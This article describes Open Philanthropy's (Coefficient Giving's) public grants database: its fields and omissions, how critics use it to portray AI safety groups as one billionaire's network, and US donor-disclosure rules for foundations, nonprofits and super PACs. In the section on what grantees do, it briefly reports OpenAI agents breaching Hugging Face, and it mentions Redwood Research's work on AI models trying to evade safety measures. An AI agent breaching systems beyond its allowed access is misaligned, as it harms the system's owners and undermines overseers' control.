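# Open Philanthropy's public grants database and its use by critics of AI safety groups

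## The funder, the groups it supports and the dispute over AI money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco and the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, meaning research and advocacy that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Most of the money it directs belongs to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, a married couple. The organisation publishes most of its grants on its website, and journalists, campaigners and officials have used these records to argue that AI safety groups are one billionaire's network rather than independent experts and charities. Companies and investors with a stake in AI policy also spend heavily on it, but much of their money passes through bodies that need not name their donors, so outsiders have far less information for tracing their funding networks.

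### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later Asana, which makes project management software. Tuna was a reporter at the *Wall Street Journal* until 2011, when she left to work full-time on giving away the couple's money. That year they set up a foundation, Good Ventures. They write in *Our Story* that they meant from the start to give away the vast majority of their wealth, but the fortune has kept growing. In late 2025 the business magazine Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal wealth at $11 billion, in addition to about $10 billion already in the foundation and more in donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants.

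Tuna spent her first year interviewing hundreds of experts. In 2011, she and Moskovitz met the staff of GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar (Karnofsky, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, 2012). GiveWell and Good Ventures began a joint project, which took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014 and, according to GiveWell (2017), became an independent organisation in June 2017. The leadership of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy still overlaps, as Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, while GiveWell's chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, sits on Coefficient Giving's.

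Coefficient Giving draws on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose how to do the most good. It compares causes before it compares charities, asking how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money already goes to it, and how far more money would help. This test leads to both antimalarial bed nets and AI, a pairing that puzzles many outsiders. Bed nets do well because they are cheap and their effect on deaths is measurable. On AI, the organisation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that in 2016 it saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive within twenty years, and that few philanthropists were then working on the risks. The case for AI was weaker on whether money would help. As late as 2020 Luke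 Muehlhauser, who directs the organisation's programme on AI governance and policy, treated it as an open question whether tighter regulation would reduce catastrophic risk or add to it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the funder set out in 2015 with a regulatory programme and hired groups to carry it out.

The movement's name has become a liability. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency magnate now in prison, was closely tied to the movement. Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". Berger told the news site Semafor in 2026 that "it definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", as quoted in TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

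### Recommending a grant and paying for it

When people say that Open Philanthropy "funds" a group, it has usually recommended a grant that someone else paid for. Its staff investigate possible grantees and decide whether to recommend a grant. A donor, in most cases Good Ventures, then decides whether to pay for it from the donor's foundation or donor-advised fund. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS, a Stanford University centre that studies philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organisation's role for the couple as "outsourced foundation staff".

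The adviser and the foundation are less independent of each other than the word "recommend" suggests, since Tuna chairs both. But Coefficient Giving disclosed in a 2025 appeal for new donors, *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, that Good Ventures passes up some opportunities its advisers consider outstanding, and gave as an example certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Other donors can fund these. Coefficient Giving was by then advising more than 20 individuals on AI safety giving, although Open Philanthropy said in a call for grant proposals that each of the other philanthropists it worked with on the issue gave far less per year than it did.

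A critic who reads "Open Philanthropy" in a grant entry as "Moskovitz and Tuna" will usually be right about whose money it was. The critic would be wrong about a group that received the organisation's advice and introductions but got its money from another donor, perhaps because Good Ventures had declined. Such cases have probably become more common. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it had stayed separate from Good Ventures so that it could one day advise other donors, and it turned each of its programmes into a fund that several donors can join.

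### How much money, and how much of it for AI

Coefficient Giving, which now runs 14 funds, reports more than 6,000 grants since 2014, totalling over $8 billion. Its press release on the renaming (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gave the equivalent total as more than $4 billion. Berger told Semafor that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, which is not enough to explain the difference. A change in what the organisation counts, such as including grants promised as well as grants paid, could account for the rest, so subtracting the older total from the newer one would not give a reliable figure for a year's giving.

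Annual figures are more reliable. Berger reports in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. Over $200 million of this came from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly 80% still came from Moskovitz and Tuna. About half of the $2 billion for 2026 is a single commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving raised this commitment from $175 million to $1 billion and calls it a one-off surge. Global health has always received the largest share of the couple's giving. According to Forbes India, they have given $308 million to the Malaria Consortium alone.

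The organisation does not break down its headline totals by cause, which is one reason critics have added up the grants themselves. The clearest official figure for AI covers only the technical AI safety team, whose grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The 2025 figure covers more than 200 grants and is about 15 percent of everything the organisation directed that year. It excludes grants for AI policy and for training people to work in the field, so total AI funding was higher.

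Open Philanthropy describes itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety but gives no percentage. In the same appeal, it puts philanthropic spending on climate change in 2023 at $9 billion to $15 billion and estimates that this was about twenty times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Open Philanthropy's $46 million in technical grants would be only 6 to 10 percent. Either it spent several times as much on AI policy and training as on technical research in 2024, or its share of the field that year was smaller than "a concentrated share" suggests. The first seems more likely, since Berger describes the technical programme as having had a slow start, but the figures are not enough to tell. They also exclude what governments and AI companies spend on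 safety.

This concentration may not last, because Berger expects new AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI go public. As TNW points out, the next large donors to AI safety would then own shares in the companies their grantees examine.

### What the groups do with it

AI safety groups are nonprofits that research, or campaign about, severe risks from advanced AI; critics call them "doomers". Some do technical research, such as Redwood Research, which studies how to keep safety measures working even when an AI model tries to get round them. Redwood received a grant of $36,566,000 in November 2025. In 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

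Policy analysis draws most of the political criticism. Think tanks such as RAND and the Center for a New American Security have used grants to study how governments might enforce rules through the chips that AI runs on, or how companies can protect a trained model from theft. Fellowships and courses bring people into the field. ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, had five fellows in its first cohort, after a $250,000 grant in 2019. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security, some at AI companies and some in government institutes. Berger and Oehlsen say they also value good journalism about where AI development is heading.

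The funder's own publications show how closely people in this field are connected. Berger notes in his letter that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Forbes India reports on Moskovitz and Tuna's financial ties to the AI companies. The couple's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 the couple moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle so that any large return would go back into philanthropy and, in Tuna's words, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor the foundation holds a stake in OpenAI.

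Berger and Oehlsen dispute that the network has one opinion, pointing to grantees who contradict each other. Two groups that Open Philanthropy had supported published conflicting papers on whether language models make biological attacks easier, and the organisation gave the top prize in an essay contest on AI risk to a paper that strongly challenged its own thinking. These examples are real, but they concern how large the risks are, and grantees can disagree about that and still press for the same bill.

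### The dispute

The US debate over AI policy has two main camps. One wants binding rules for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Such rules might require companies to test for dangerous abilities, publish their safety plans or report serious incidents. The other camp wants a light federal standard that preempts, or overrides, state law. It argues that fifty sets of rules would burden American companies and help China catch up. Someone can favour strict rules and still prefer that Congress write them, so the dispute is mostly over how much a federal law would demand and whether states may go further or act first.

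Coefficient Giving sides with the first camp on a narrow set of questions. Berger and Oehlsen think governments have a crucial role in reducing catastrophic risks. They speak well of proposals that would require large developers to adopt safety practices, including California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. They add that they have funded some but not all of the policy work they admire. They are typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst cases, and they often find rules for smaller harms too restrictive. In 2026 the organisation hired Caleb Watney from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to lead its US AI policy work and government relations. Berger and Oehlsen also say that AI's growing economic importance has produced new, well-funded opposition to many AI safety efforts.

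Both camps work through a handful of legal forms, and who can see the money depends heavily on which one a donor picks:

- A charity, or 501(c)(3) after the section of the US tax code, can do research, education and a limited amount of lobbying, but may not support or oppose candidates.
- A social welfare group, or 501(c)(4), can lobby without that limit and may campaign in elections, so long as campaigning is not its main purpose.
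- A trade association, or 501(c)(6), promotes the common interests of the businesses that belong to it, often by lobbying.
- A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates, and must name its donors.
- Dark money is political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify, whatever form it travels through.

Open Philanthropy chose to disclose more than these forms require. The name it adopted in 2014 referred to this openness. In its early years, it published notes from nearly every conversation its staff had with experts, and even wrote about the possible downsides of people it had just hired. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving's communications director explains that this level of openness became impractical as the organisation grew. She does not mention political attacks as a reason.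 The reorganisation also replaced the single grants database with separate lists for each fund.

The funder has long had reason to know that visible funding can be a political liability. In its 2025 appeal, it told prospective donors that a policy group's sources of funding affect its standing and influence, that right-of-center groups do better with recognisably right-of-center backers, and that many of its best grantees want less than half of their income to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. These problems would exist even if the funder had never published a grant, because a dominant funder is hard to hide and people in a small field talk. The harder question is whether publishing its grants exposed the funder and its grantees to attacks that less open spenders escaped.

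## What the grants database records and what it leaves out

Open Philanthropy published a table row and a page with a few sentences of explanation for most of its grants. The table had columns for the grant's title, recipient, focus area (the funder's name for the cause the grant served), amount and date. *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy on the dataset-sharing site DataHub, has the same five fields, and neither table has a column for the donor.

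### One entry, field by field

The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from different countries discuss how to reduce the risks of AI. Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum*, part of a reference site that copies Open Philanthropy's data, lists the group's entry as "Operating Expenses". On the page for that entry, Open Philanthropy reported recommending two grants totalling $1,167,513 to the group "to support its work on AI policy", within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, and gave no further explanation.

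The recipient's name is probably the most useful field, since it leads to the group's website, staff and tax returns, but it isn't always reliable. The Packard Foundation's page for the "SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute" lists two grants to what is almost certainly the Safe AI Forum, but someone who searched Packard's records for "Safe AI Forum" could miss them. Sometimes the recipient only hosts the group that the grant is meant to help. Open Philanthropy recommended $990,000 to the Effective Ventures Foundation USA so that the Centre for Effective Altruism could become independent of it. A recipient may also choose what to fund. When Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5 million, it let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money, and he divided it among several initiatives.

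The amount is exact to the dollar, but in the Safe AI Forum's case it covers two grants. A reader cannot tell whether they were equal, whether one renewed the other, or how long the money had to last. Some summaries do give a term. Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years to the Effective Institutions Project, for example, partly for outreach on AI governance. Without a term, a reader cannot tell whether a large grant covered one well-funded year or several years on a tight budget. The database also lists only Open Philanthropy's grants, so it does not show how much a group depends on them. Open Philanthropy was not the Safe AI Forum's only backer, since Packard gave $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the Dialogues.

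Amounts can also change after publication. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts* reproduces an entry for a $345,000 grant towards a survey of AI experts, with a note that Open Philanthropy updated the figure in March 2024. Accurate copies of the table downloaded before and after that month would therefore give different totals.

The dates let a reader check whether money arrived before or after a group took a position on a bill. But each row has only one date, so an entry that covers two grants doesn't show when Open Philanthropy made each one. Open Philanthropy also published entries some time after making the grants, so the date in the table isn't the date a grant became public.

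The focus area shows why the funder was interested in a grant, but it is a poor guide to everything the funder spent on AI. Open Philanthropy filed $2,344,072 for AI fellowships at ERA and $209,765 for the running costs of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". A search limited to "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would miss both but include $580,236 for Good Ancestors Policy, for the stated purpose of advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. The renaming to Coefficient Giving made comparisons over time harder still, because the funder split the capacity-building programme's work between two new funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund.

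The stated purpose of a grant is the entry most open to interpretation. "Operating expenses" suggests money for rent and salaries, whatever the staff work on, while "its work on AI policy" suggests a narrower aim. Packard describes its support for the group as a way to bring leading scientists together. All three descriptions could be true of the same organisation, but a critic and a defender would quote different ones. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the funder's communications team drafted the text, the staff member who had investigated the grant approved it, and the grantee sometimes suggested corrections. The wording is therefore decent evidence of how the funder was willing to describe a grant in public, but weaker evidence of any terms attached to the money.

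The database has no donor column, which limits how far readers can trace the money. They have to assume that Good Ventures paid, and that assumption is less safe for recent grants than for older ones. Coefficient Giving lists the contributors to each fund who agree to be named, but the list does not link them to particular grants.

### From long write-ups to short summaries

In its early years, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of each grant, including its hopes and reservations, a practice that came from GiveWell. It later reduced these write-ups to a few sentences on a grant page.

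In a post that first appeared on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy described spending weeks or even months negotiating with a grantee over a single write-up. Writing about its own results also meant judging other people's work, and it did not want good groups to avoid it for that reason, so it gave grantees a standing right to take back non-public information. It still thought the effort worthwhile, because drafting for the public exposed mistakes in its thinking and because readers who could check one claim in detail had grounds to trust the rest. It called transparency "a costly but essential goal", but added that it would seriously consider dropping the emphasis on it if it could do more good that way.

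Even then, Open Philanthropy wrote very little about a grant when its staff were short of time or when the grantee disliked what the staff wanted to say. It saw an advantage in occasionally writing little for ordinary reasons, because a short page would then not stand out as a sign of trouble.

In September 2016, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that detailed write-ups would no longer be the default. He argued that the organisation had confused sharing what it learned, so that other donors could use it, with explaining nearly every decision, so that outsiders could check it. GiveWell needed to explain its decisions because its product was advice to the public. Open Philanthropy's job was to give money away well, often to high-risk projects whose full justification would not fit in a public document.

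Most of his case concerned the staff time that public writing took. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy had taken more than 70 hours of his own time, plus that of many colleagues, and still only outlined the reasoning. The public had offered few useful criticisms in return, and the organisation relied on specialists for most of those. A change in procedure had also added work. Programme officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it publicly, but by 2016 other staff wrote the public version separately, and it no longer served an internal purpose.

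Karnofsky kept the database, and in most cases a grant without a detailed write-up would still appear there with its date, amount, recipient and a link to the relevant focus area. He also said that the organisation had begun to use the word "openness" instead of "transparency", because "transparency" suggested completeness. The distinction is fair to the funder, but it was easy to miss because the organisation's name included "Open".

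### What Karnofsky foresaw

Karnofsky's argument was less about controversy than cost, but he named specific risks. In policy work, too much detail about grantees' plans and reasoning could help people with directly opposing goals anticipate what the grantees would do. Some opponents might harass Open Philanthropy. Others might misread its thinking, which could damage its reputation as a funder, employer and partner for years. As an example of such misreading, he said some people would think anyone working on AI risk was alarmist and hostile to technology, while others would think they were obsessed with technology and overconfident. He believed Open Philanthropy had largely managed these risks so far by taking great care over what it wrote.

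Karnofsky also saw that publishing only a grant's date, amount and recipient could cause trouble. It might reveal the funder's tactics on a contested issue, or look bad without an explanation that would take too long to write. In such cases, which he expected to be rare, the organisation would generally hold the entry back until it had worked out how to talk about the grant.

Karnofsky correctly predicted the kinds of hostility to come, but his precautions applied to each grant separately. He did not discuss how readers could combine hundreds of individually harmless entries, which is how critics have since made much of their case. Critics can also claim that a group belongs to a billionaire's network using only the recipient, amount and focus area, all of which he kept public. They don't need the reasoning he proposed to publish less of. Cutting that reasoning may even have made the remaining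 facts easier to misread, since long write-ups showed where the funder had doubts about a grantee.

He also described the reputational damage as harm to Open Philanthropy. The post does not discuss the possibility that a think tank might lose standing with legislators merely because its name was in the table. The earlier post on GiveWell's blog had raised the concern that working with the funder could be risky for groups, but the risk it described was that the funder would publish frank remarks about their performance.

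### Grants that are missing, late or combined

By 2025 Open Philanthropy was publishing "almost all" of its grants, according to its description of the process, and it gave three main reasons for leaving some out. Some grantees lived under governments with a history of targeting people who run charitable projects. Some worked on contentious political issues, where publicity could help their opponents prepare. Others asked for privacy. The funder's current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, puts the published share at "the vast majority" and allows similar exceptions for safety, for privacy, and for grants that publicity would make much less effective.

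The exception for political work matters most because it covers the grants critics most want to see. Many AI policy grants appear in the database, including the Safe AI Forum's. But the funder doesn't publish a count of what it withholds, so outsiders cannot tell how many policy grants are missing or how much they total. Critics' totals may therefore be too low, and the funder's defenders cannot claim that the website lists every grant.

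Other omissions are more routine. Open Philanthropy published some contracts that resembled grants, such as payment for research on a priority topic, and left out the rest. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that the database excluded some gifts, including those on which staff advised Good Ventures in areas beyond Open Philanthropy's own programmes. In 2023 the organisation stopped naming most individuals who received grants and removed some names from old pages, although other people's earlier copies may still contain them.

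Some entries also cover many grants. Open Philanthropy gave its fellowship for university organisers as an example of a group of grants that shared one page. This may partly explain why Longterm Wiki's copy of the data holds about 2,600 entries, while Coefficient Giving reports having made more than 6,000 grants. The wiki's copy may also be incomplete, and the funder's total includes newer grants. "The vast majority of grants" could still be accurate if a few hundred entries each cover several awards, but counting rows would then undercount the grants.

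Coefficient Giving typically publishes an entry within a few months of making a grant, and sometimes waits for the grantee to announce it first. Under the old system, a backlog of unwritten pages could also delay entries. The total for the current year will therefore almost always be too low, and the previous year's total may be too low as well.

Coefficient Giving states its commitment less firmly in its *Privacy Policy* (2026), telling applicants that "many" grants appear in the funds' databases. Lawyers tend to prefer cautious wording in such documents, so this is weak evidence that the practice has changed.

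### The end of the summary pages

Coefficient Giving says it published the brief grant summaries from 2012 to mid-2025. It still links to them but no longer writes them for most new grants. To find out what a more recent grant was for, a reader has to rely mainly on the database entry and whatever the grantee has published.

Coefficient Giving has given no public reason for stopping the summaries. Its policy page records the change without explaining it, and neither its essay on the new name nor its staff's answers to questions on the Effective Altruism Forum mention the summaries. The nearest thing to an explanation is the communications director's remark, in Coefficient Giving's account of the renaming, that "radical transparency didn't scale well", but she was referring to other practices from the early years.

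Several explanations fit the timing. The leadership had already decided in February 2025 to explore a new name and overhaul the website. The number of grants was rising, and each summary took at least two people's time. Political criticism was also rising. Nothing public shows which of these mattered, so critics who present the change as a cover-up have no more evidence than supporters who present it as self-defence.

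Replacing the single database with a list for each fund has made the records harder to use as a whole. The old site let anyone download the full table as a single file, and DataHub preserved the link. Coefficient Giving's current policy page does not mention a download. Someone who wanted a complete table would have to combine the old records with the lists of 14 funds and decide how the new categories match the old ones.

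### Other readers, and other foundations

Most people who have worked on this data seem to have wanted to give money, get money or understand the field. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from 2026, is for people seeking grants, choosing where to donate or looking for grantmaking jobs. It uses the lists of Coefficient Giving's two most relevant funds to estimate that the organisation gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, in 226 grants. The technical AI safety team reported $157 million for the year, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much went to policy, training and other work.

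The estimate could be wrong in either direction. One of the two funds also pays for work that has little to do with AI, including support for the effective altruism community. On the other hand, the total of unpublished AI grants is unknown, according to a footnote in the bulletin. The count of grants also looks low. The technical team alone reported more than 200 in 2025, which would leave only about two dozen for everything else in both funds. Grouped entries, late entries or withheld grants could each explain the low count.

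Delays in publishing grants have already misled a friendly researcher. In *Historical EA funding data*, Rubens (2025) combined the grant lists of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and two smaller funders with summary figures from a fifth organisation, removing duplicates and adjusting for inflation. For 2025 he estimated how complete each list was and scaled it up accordingly, for example by doubling GiveWell's grants for the first half of the year. He first concluded that giving had declined steadily since 2022, then withdrew some of his observations after adding more data. A commenter, citing another discussion, suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The figure is second-hand, but if it is even roughly right, a fast-growing programme would have appeared to shrink.

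Combined databases make the records useful to people with quite different aims. DataHub's list of improvements for its copy includes a diagram of the money flowing from Open Philanthropy to its major grantees. A donor might use the diagram to find gaps in the field, and a campaigner could include it unchanged in a report about undue influence.

A searchable list of grants is not unusual for a large foundation. Carnegie Corporation's *Grants Database* goes back to 2004 and gives amounts, descriptions, dates and durations. Surdna Foundation's *Grants Database* includes the duration and whether a grant is still active, and Heising-Simons Foundation's *Search our awards* gives the purpose, programme, amount and year. Packard gives the length of each grant in months, which is missing from Open Philanthropy's Safe AI Forum entry. These foundations all chose to publish, so they do not show how common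 the practice is. For funders that want less exposure, *Share your grants data*, from the nonprofit data service Candid, offers to list a grantmaker as "Anonymous Funder" or to record many grants as one total to an unnamed recipient.

Open Philanthropy differed from these foundations mainly in what it published alongside the database, especially in the early years, when it wrote about its doubts about the groups it was funding. It was sometimes less informative than they were about the basic facts of a grant. Carnegie's entry for a teacher-training grant in March 2026 includes the exact date, the length of the grant, the reasons for the Delta region's teacher shortage, and the grantee's plan to address it. By then, Coefficient Giving had stopped writing even a short summary for most of its grants.

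## What the law makes each kind of funder disclose

Even without Open Philanthropy's database, outsiders could have found much of its giving in tax filings. American law makes most nonprofits publish an annual return, and political committees and lobbyists file their own reports. These filings differ in how much they show and how soon they appear.

### Foundations, charities and companies

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person, family or company. Its annual return, Form 990-PF, is public and lists each grant with the recipient, the amount and a short purpose. It also names the foundation's large donors. Private foundations can't keep contributors' identities from the public as other nonprofits can, according to the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. The Council on Foundations' *Public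 Disclosure Requirements for Foundations* adds that a foundation must make its last three years of returns available to anyone who asks.

A public charity draws on a wider range of donors or does charitable work itself. Most AI safety groups and think tanks are public charities. They list their grants of more than $5,000 to American organisations on Form 990, along with the purpose of each grant. They must also name their large donors to the IRS on an attachment called Schedule B, but the IRS lets them remove the names from the public copy. A think tank's return therefore won't usually show that Good Ventures paid for its work, so anyone tracing the money has to start with Good Ventures' return, which will show it.

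This method fails with donor-advised funds. The charity that runs the accounts, called the sponsor, may have thousands of them and reports all their grants in one list. A reader can see that the sponsor sent $2 million to an AI policy group, but not which account holder recommended the grant. The donor's gift to the account appears only on a personal tax return, which is confidential.

A limited liability company (LLC) discloses even less, because the law treats it as an ordinary business. It files no public list of gifts, and a charity that receives its money can keep the LLC's name private. Wealthy families often combine an LLC with donor-advised funds and a foundation. Slides from UTCLE, a continuing-education programme for lawyers in Texas, list "privacy/anonymity versus transparency/disclosure" among the considerations in designing such a structure, alongside tax efficiency and flexibility.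 A donor may use an LLC just to invest in companies as well as give to charities, so the choice is weak evidence that the donor wants to hide.

### The 2020 rule on donor names

Social welfare groups and trade associations also file Form 990, where they report the grants they make and how much they spend on politics and lobbying. The public has never had a general right to see their donors' names, but the IRS used to receive the name of anyone who gave one of these groups $5,000 or more in a year.

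The IRS tried to end this requirement in 2018. A federal court in Montana threw out the change because the agency had skipped the procedure for making regulations, according to Nossaman's *New IRS Rule Allows Many Nonprofits to Withhold Donor Information* (2020). According to Steptoe's *Treasury and IRS Finalize Donor Disclosure Rollback*, the court ruled in July 2019, and the Treasury proposed similar rules that September, this time inviting public comment. The Treasury published the final version on 28 May 2020.

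Under the final rule, a social welfare group or trade association reports the amount of each large contribution but not the contributor's name. An outsider may therefore learn that one contributor gave a trade association $20 million, but not who it was. The group must still keep the names in its own records in case the IRS examines it, as Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020) explains. Charities and political organisations under section 527 of the tax code must still give the IRS their donors' names.

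The Treasury argued that the IRS doesn't need these names every year to administer the tax laws, and that collecting them creates risks and burdens. Many of the 8,387 people and groups who commented on the proposal feared a surge of anonymous money in election campaigns, according to Proskauer's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Nonprofit Donor Disclosure Requirements* (2020). The rule made the IRS less likely to notice an improper donor in a routine filing, but journalists and voters couldn't see the names before 2020 either. People who blame the rule for the secrecy of industry money in AI politics are mostly objecting to donor secrecy that existed long before it.

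The rule was still in force as of the latest IRS documents. *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024) applied it, and *Forms, Schedules, and Instructions for U.S. Tax-Exempt Returns*, a package that appears to date from November 2025, repeats it. States can ask for more information, and National Law Review's *IRS Releases Final Regulations Regarding Donor Disclosure* advises nonprofits to check the rules wherever they operate.

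### Super PACs and lobbyists

Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which puts the reports online. They must name everyone who gives more than $200 in a year and list their own spending by payee, date, amount and purpose. They report large purchases of election advertising within a day or two, but can take longer to disclose their donors. In a year without a federal election, a super PAC may report only twice, so a January gift may not be disclosed until the end of July. The last report before an election covers activity only up to 20 days before the vote, so voters may not learn who gave after that until the election is over.

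A super PAC must name its donors to the FEC, and these can include other organisations. If a social welfare group gives it $5 million, the group appears in the FEC report, but the group's own donors usually don't. A social welfare group that buys election advertising itself must report the spending to the FEC, but it generally has to name only donors who gave for election purposes.

Federal lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress, due 20 days after the quarter ends. The reports name the client, the issues and often the bills, and round the sums to the nearest $10,000. They don't cover most advertising, research or efforts to get voters to call Congress, and they rarely show who funds the client. They are good evidence of which bills a company cared about, but a poor measure of its total spending to influence policy.

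| Vehicle | Are donors public? | Are recipients, amounts and purposes public? | Where | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes, large donors | Yes | Form 990-PF | 5 to 22 months |
| Public charity | No | Yes, for larger grants | Form 990 | 5 to 22 months |
| Donor-advised fund | No | Yes, but with no link to the account holder | Sponsor's Form 990 | 5 to 22 months |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | No, with narrow exceptions for election spending | Yes, for larger grants; only totals for much other spending | Form 990; FEC for election spending | 5 to 22 months; often days for election spending |
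| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | No, with the same exceptions | As for social welfare groups | Form 990; FEC for election spending | 5 to 22 months; often days for election spending |
| Super PAC | Yes, above $200 a year, though a donor may be another group | Yes | FEC | Days for large election purchases; up to 7 months for donors |
| Limited liability company | No | No | No public return | Not applicable |
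| Registered lobbyist | Names the client, rarely the client's funders | Rounded sums, issues and bills | Congress's lobbying databases | 3 weeks to 4 months |

### How late a tax return can be

A nonprofit's annual return is due four and a half months after its year ends, and the nonprofit can get a six-month extension by asking. If a charity whose accounts follow the calendar year pays a grant in January 2025, its return for that year is due on 15 May 2026, or with the extension on 16 November, since the 15th is a Sunday. The grant could lawfully stay out of the public record for about 22 months. A grant paid in December 2025 would be on the same return and could appear after about 11 months.

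Tax returns disclose grants slowly by the standards of AI politics. California's legislature took up its AI safety bill, SB 53, in January 2025, and the governor signed it in September. A reporter relying on tax returns to learn who had paid a group to work on the bill that January might have had to wait until more than a year after the signing. A grant from Open Philanthropy could have appeared in its database while legislators were still debating, since entries were usually posted within a few months.

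On 15 May 2024, the last day of the extension the law allows, an officer signed Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year from July 2022 to June 2023. Grants from July 2022 therefore became public about 22 months later. Readers may then have to wait for the IRS to process a return and for other sites to copy it. The most recent year in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page in the news organisation's free database of nonprofit returns, ends in June 2024, although the extended deadline for the following year's return was in May 2026.

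### One year of Good Ventures' grants

A critic could build much of the case against AI safety groups from compulsory disclosure alone, as the return for 2022–23 shows. Unlike the database, the return names the donor. Moskovitz contributed $1.91 billion that year, nearly all of it in shares he transferred on a single day in June 2023. The only other contributor listed is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, which gave $161,864.

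Good Ventures Foundation paid out $320.9 million in grants that year. Several recipients feature in arguments about Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington. Georgetown University received $17.89 million for its Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in government offices and think tanks, received $11.84 million. The Center for AI Safety received $9.19 million, and RAND received $26.67 million in four payments.

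The return gives much less help with what the money was for. It lists the purpose of all four RAND payments, and of those to Horizon and the Center for AI Safety, as "general support", and the CSET entry gives only the centre's name. Payments whose purpose or recipient plainly refers to AI total roughly $35 million, while CSET, Horizon and RAND received another $56 million in entries that don't mention AI. Searching the return for "AI" would miss that $56 million. A reader who already knew the three organisations would find it in minutes, but couldn't tell how much of it was for work on AI.

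Open Philanthropy's focus areas and summaries helped with this problem. They also helped readers avoid simple mistakes, such as confusing two grantees with similar names. The return lists $3 million for the "ARC Research Institute", which appears to be a biomedical institute in Palo Alto, and $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group also known as ARC.

The return is more informative than the database in a few respects. It lists nearly 200 people who received scholarships and prizes, some for AI research or technology policy, and the amount each received, while the database now omits most individuals. A foundation that gives to a business, or to a foreign group without American charity status, must also monitor and report how the recipient spends the money. Good Ventures' return therefore records that Metaculus, a forecasting company, had spent about $1.6 million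 of a $5.5 million grant, and gives the date of each payment.

The two records can't be compared row by row. The return counts payments made from July through June, whereas a database entry can list an entire multi-year grant under one date. For example, the Center for a New American Security received $1.53 million for AI policy in 2022–23, and the return lists another $3.28 million as approved for later payment. If both sums belong to one grant, the database would show $4.8 million in one row. A researcher who compared that row with the year's payments would wrongly conclude that one record was missing money.

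### What critics would know without the database

According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of the organisation's staff work for one of two bodies that don't make grants. An LLC employs the people who investigate and recommend grants, and a nonprofit employs most of the researchers. The grants come from Good Ventures, donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and a social welfare group called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund.

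Most of these routes would leave a public record even without the database. The public charity and the Action Fund have to list their larger grants, and because both carry Coefficient Giving's name, a reader could easily link a grant to the organisation. Good Ventures' return also identifies the Action Fund as a body under common control. It would be harder to tell who originally gave the money, particularly at the public charity. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's structure page said that this charity housed the funds to which several donors contributed.

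Only the donor-advised funds would completely hide a grant's connection to Moskovitz and Tuna. A grant from one of these accounts would appear in the sponsor's return among grants from other account holders, with nothing to connect it to the couple or their advisers. On its return, Good Ventures reported no transfers in 2022–23 to social welfare groups or to any donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advised. Any money from the couple in such funds or groups must therefore have arrived some other way, most likely as direct personal gifts, which no public return would show.

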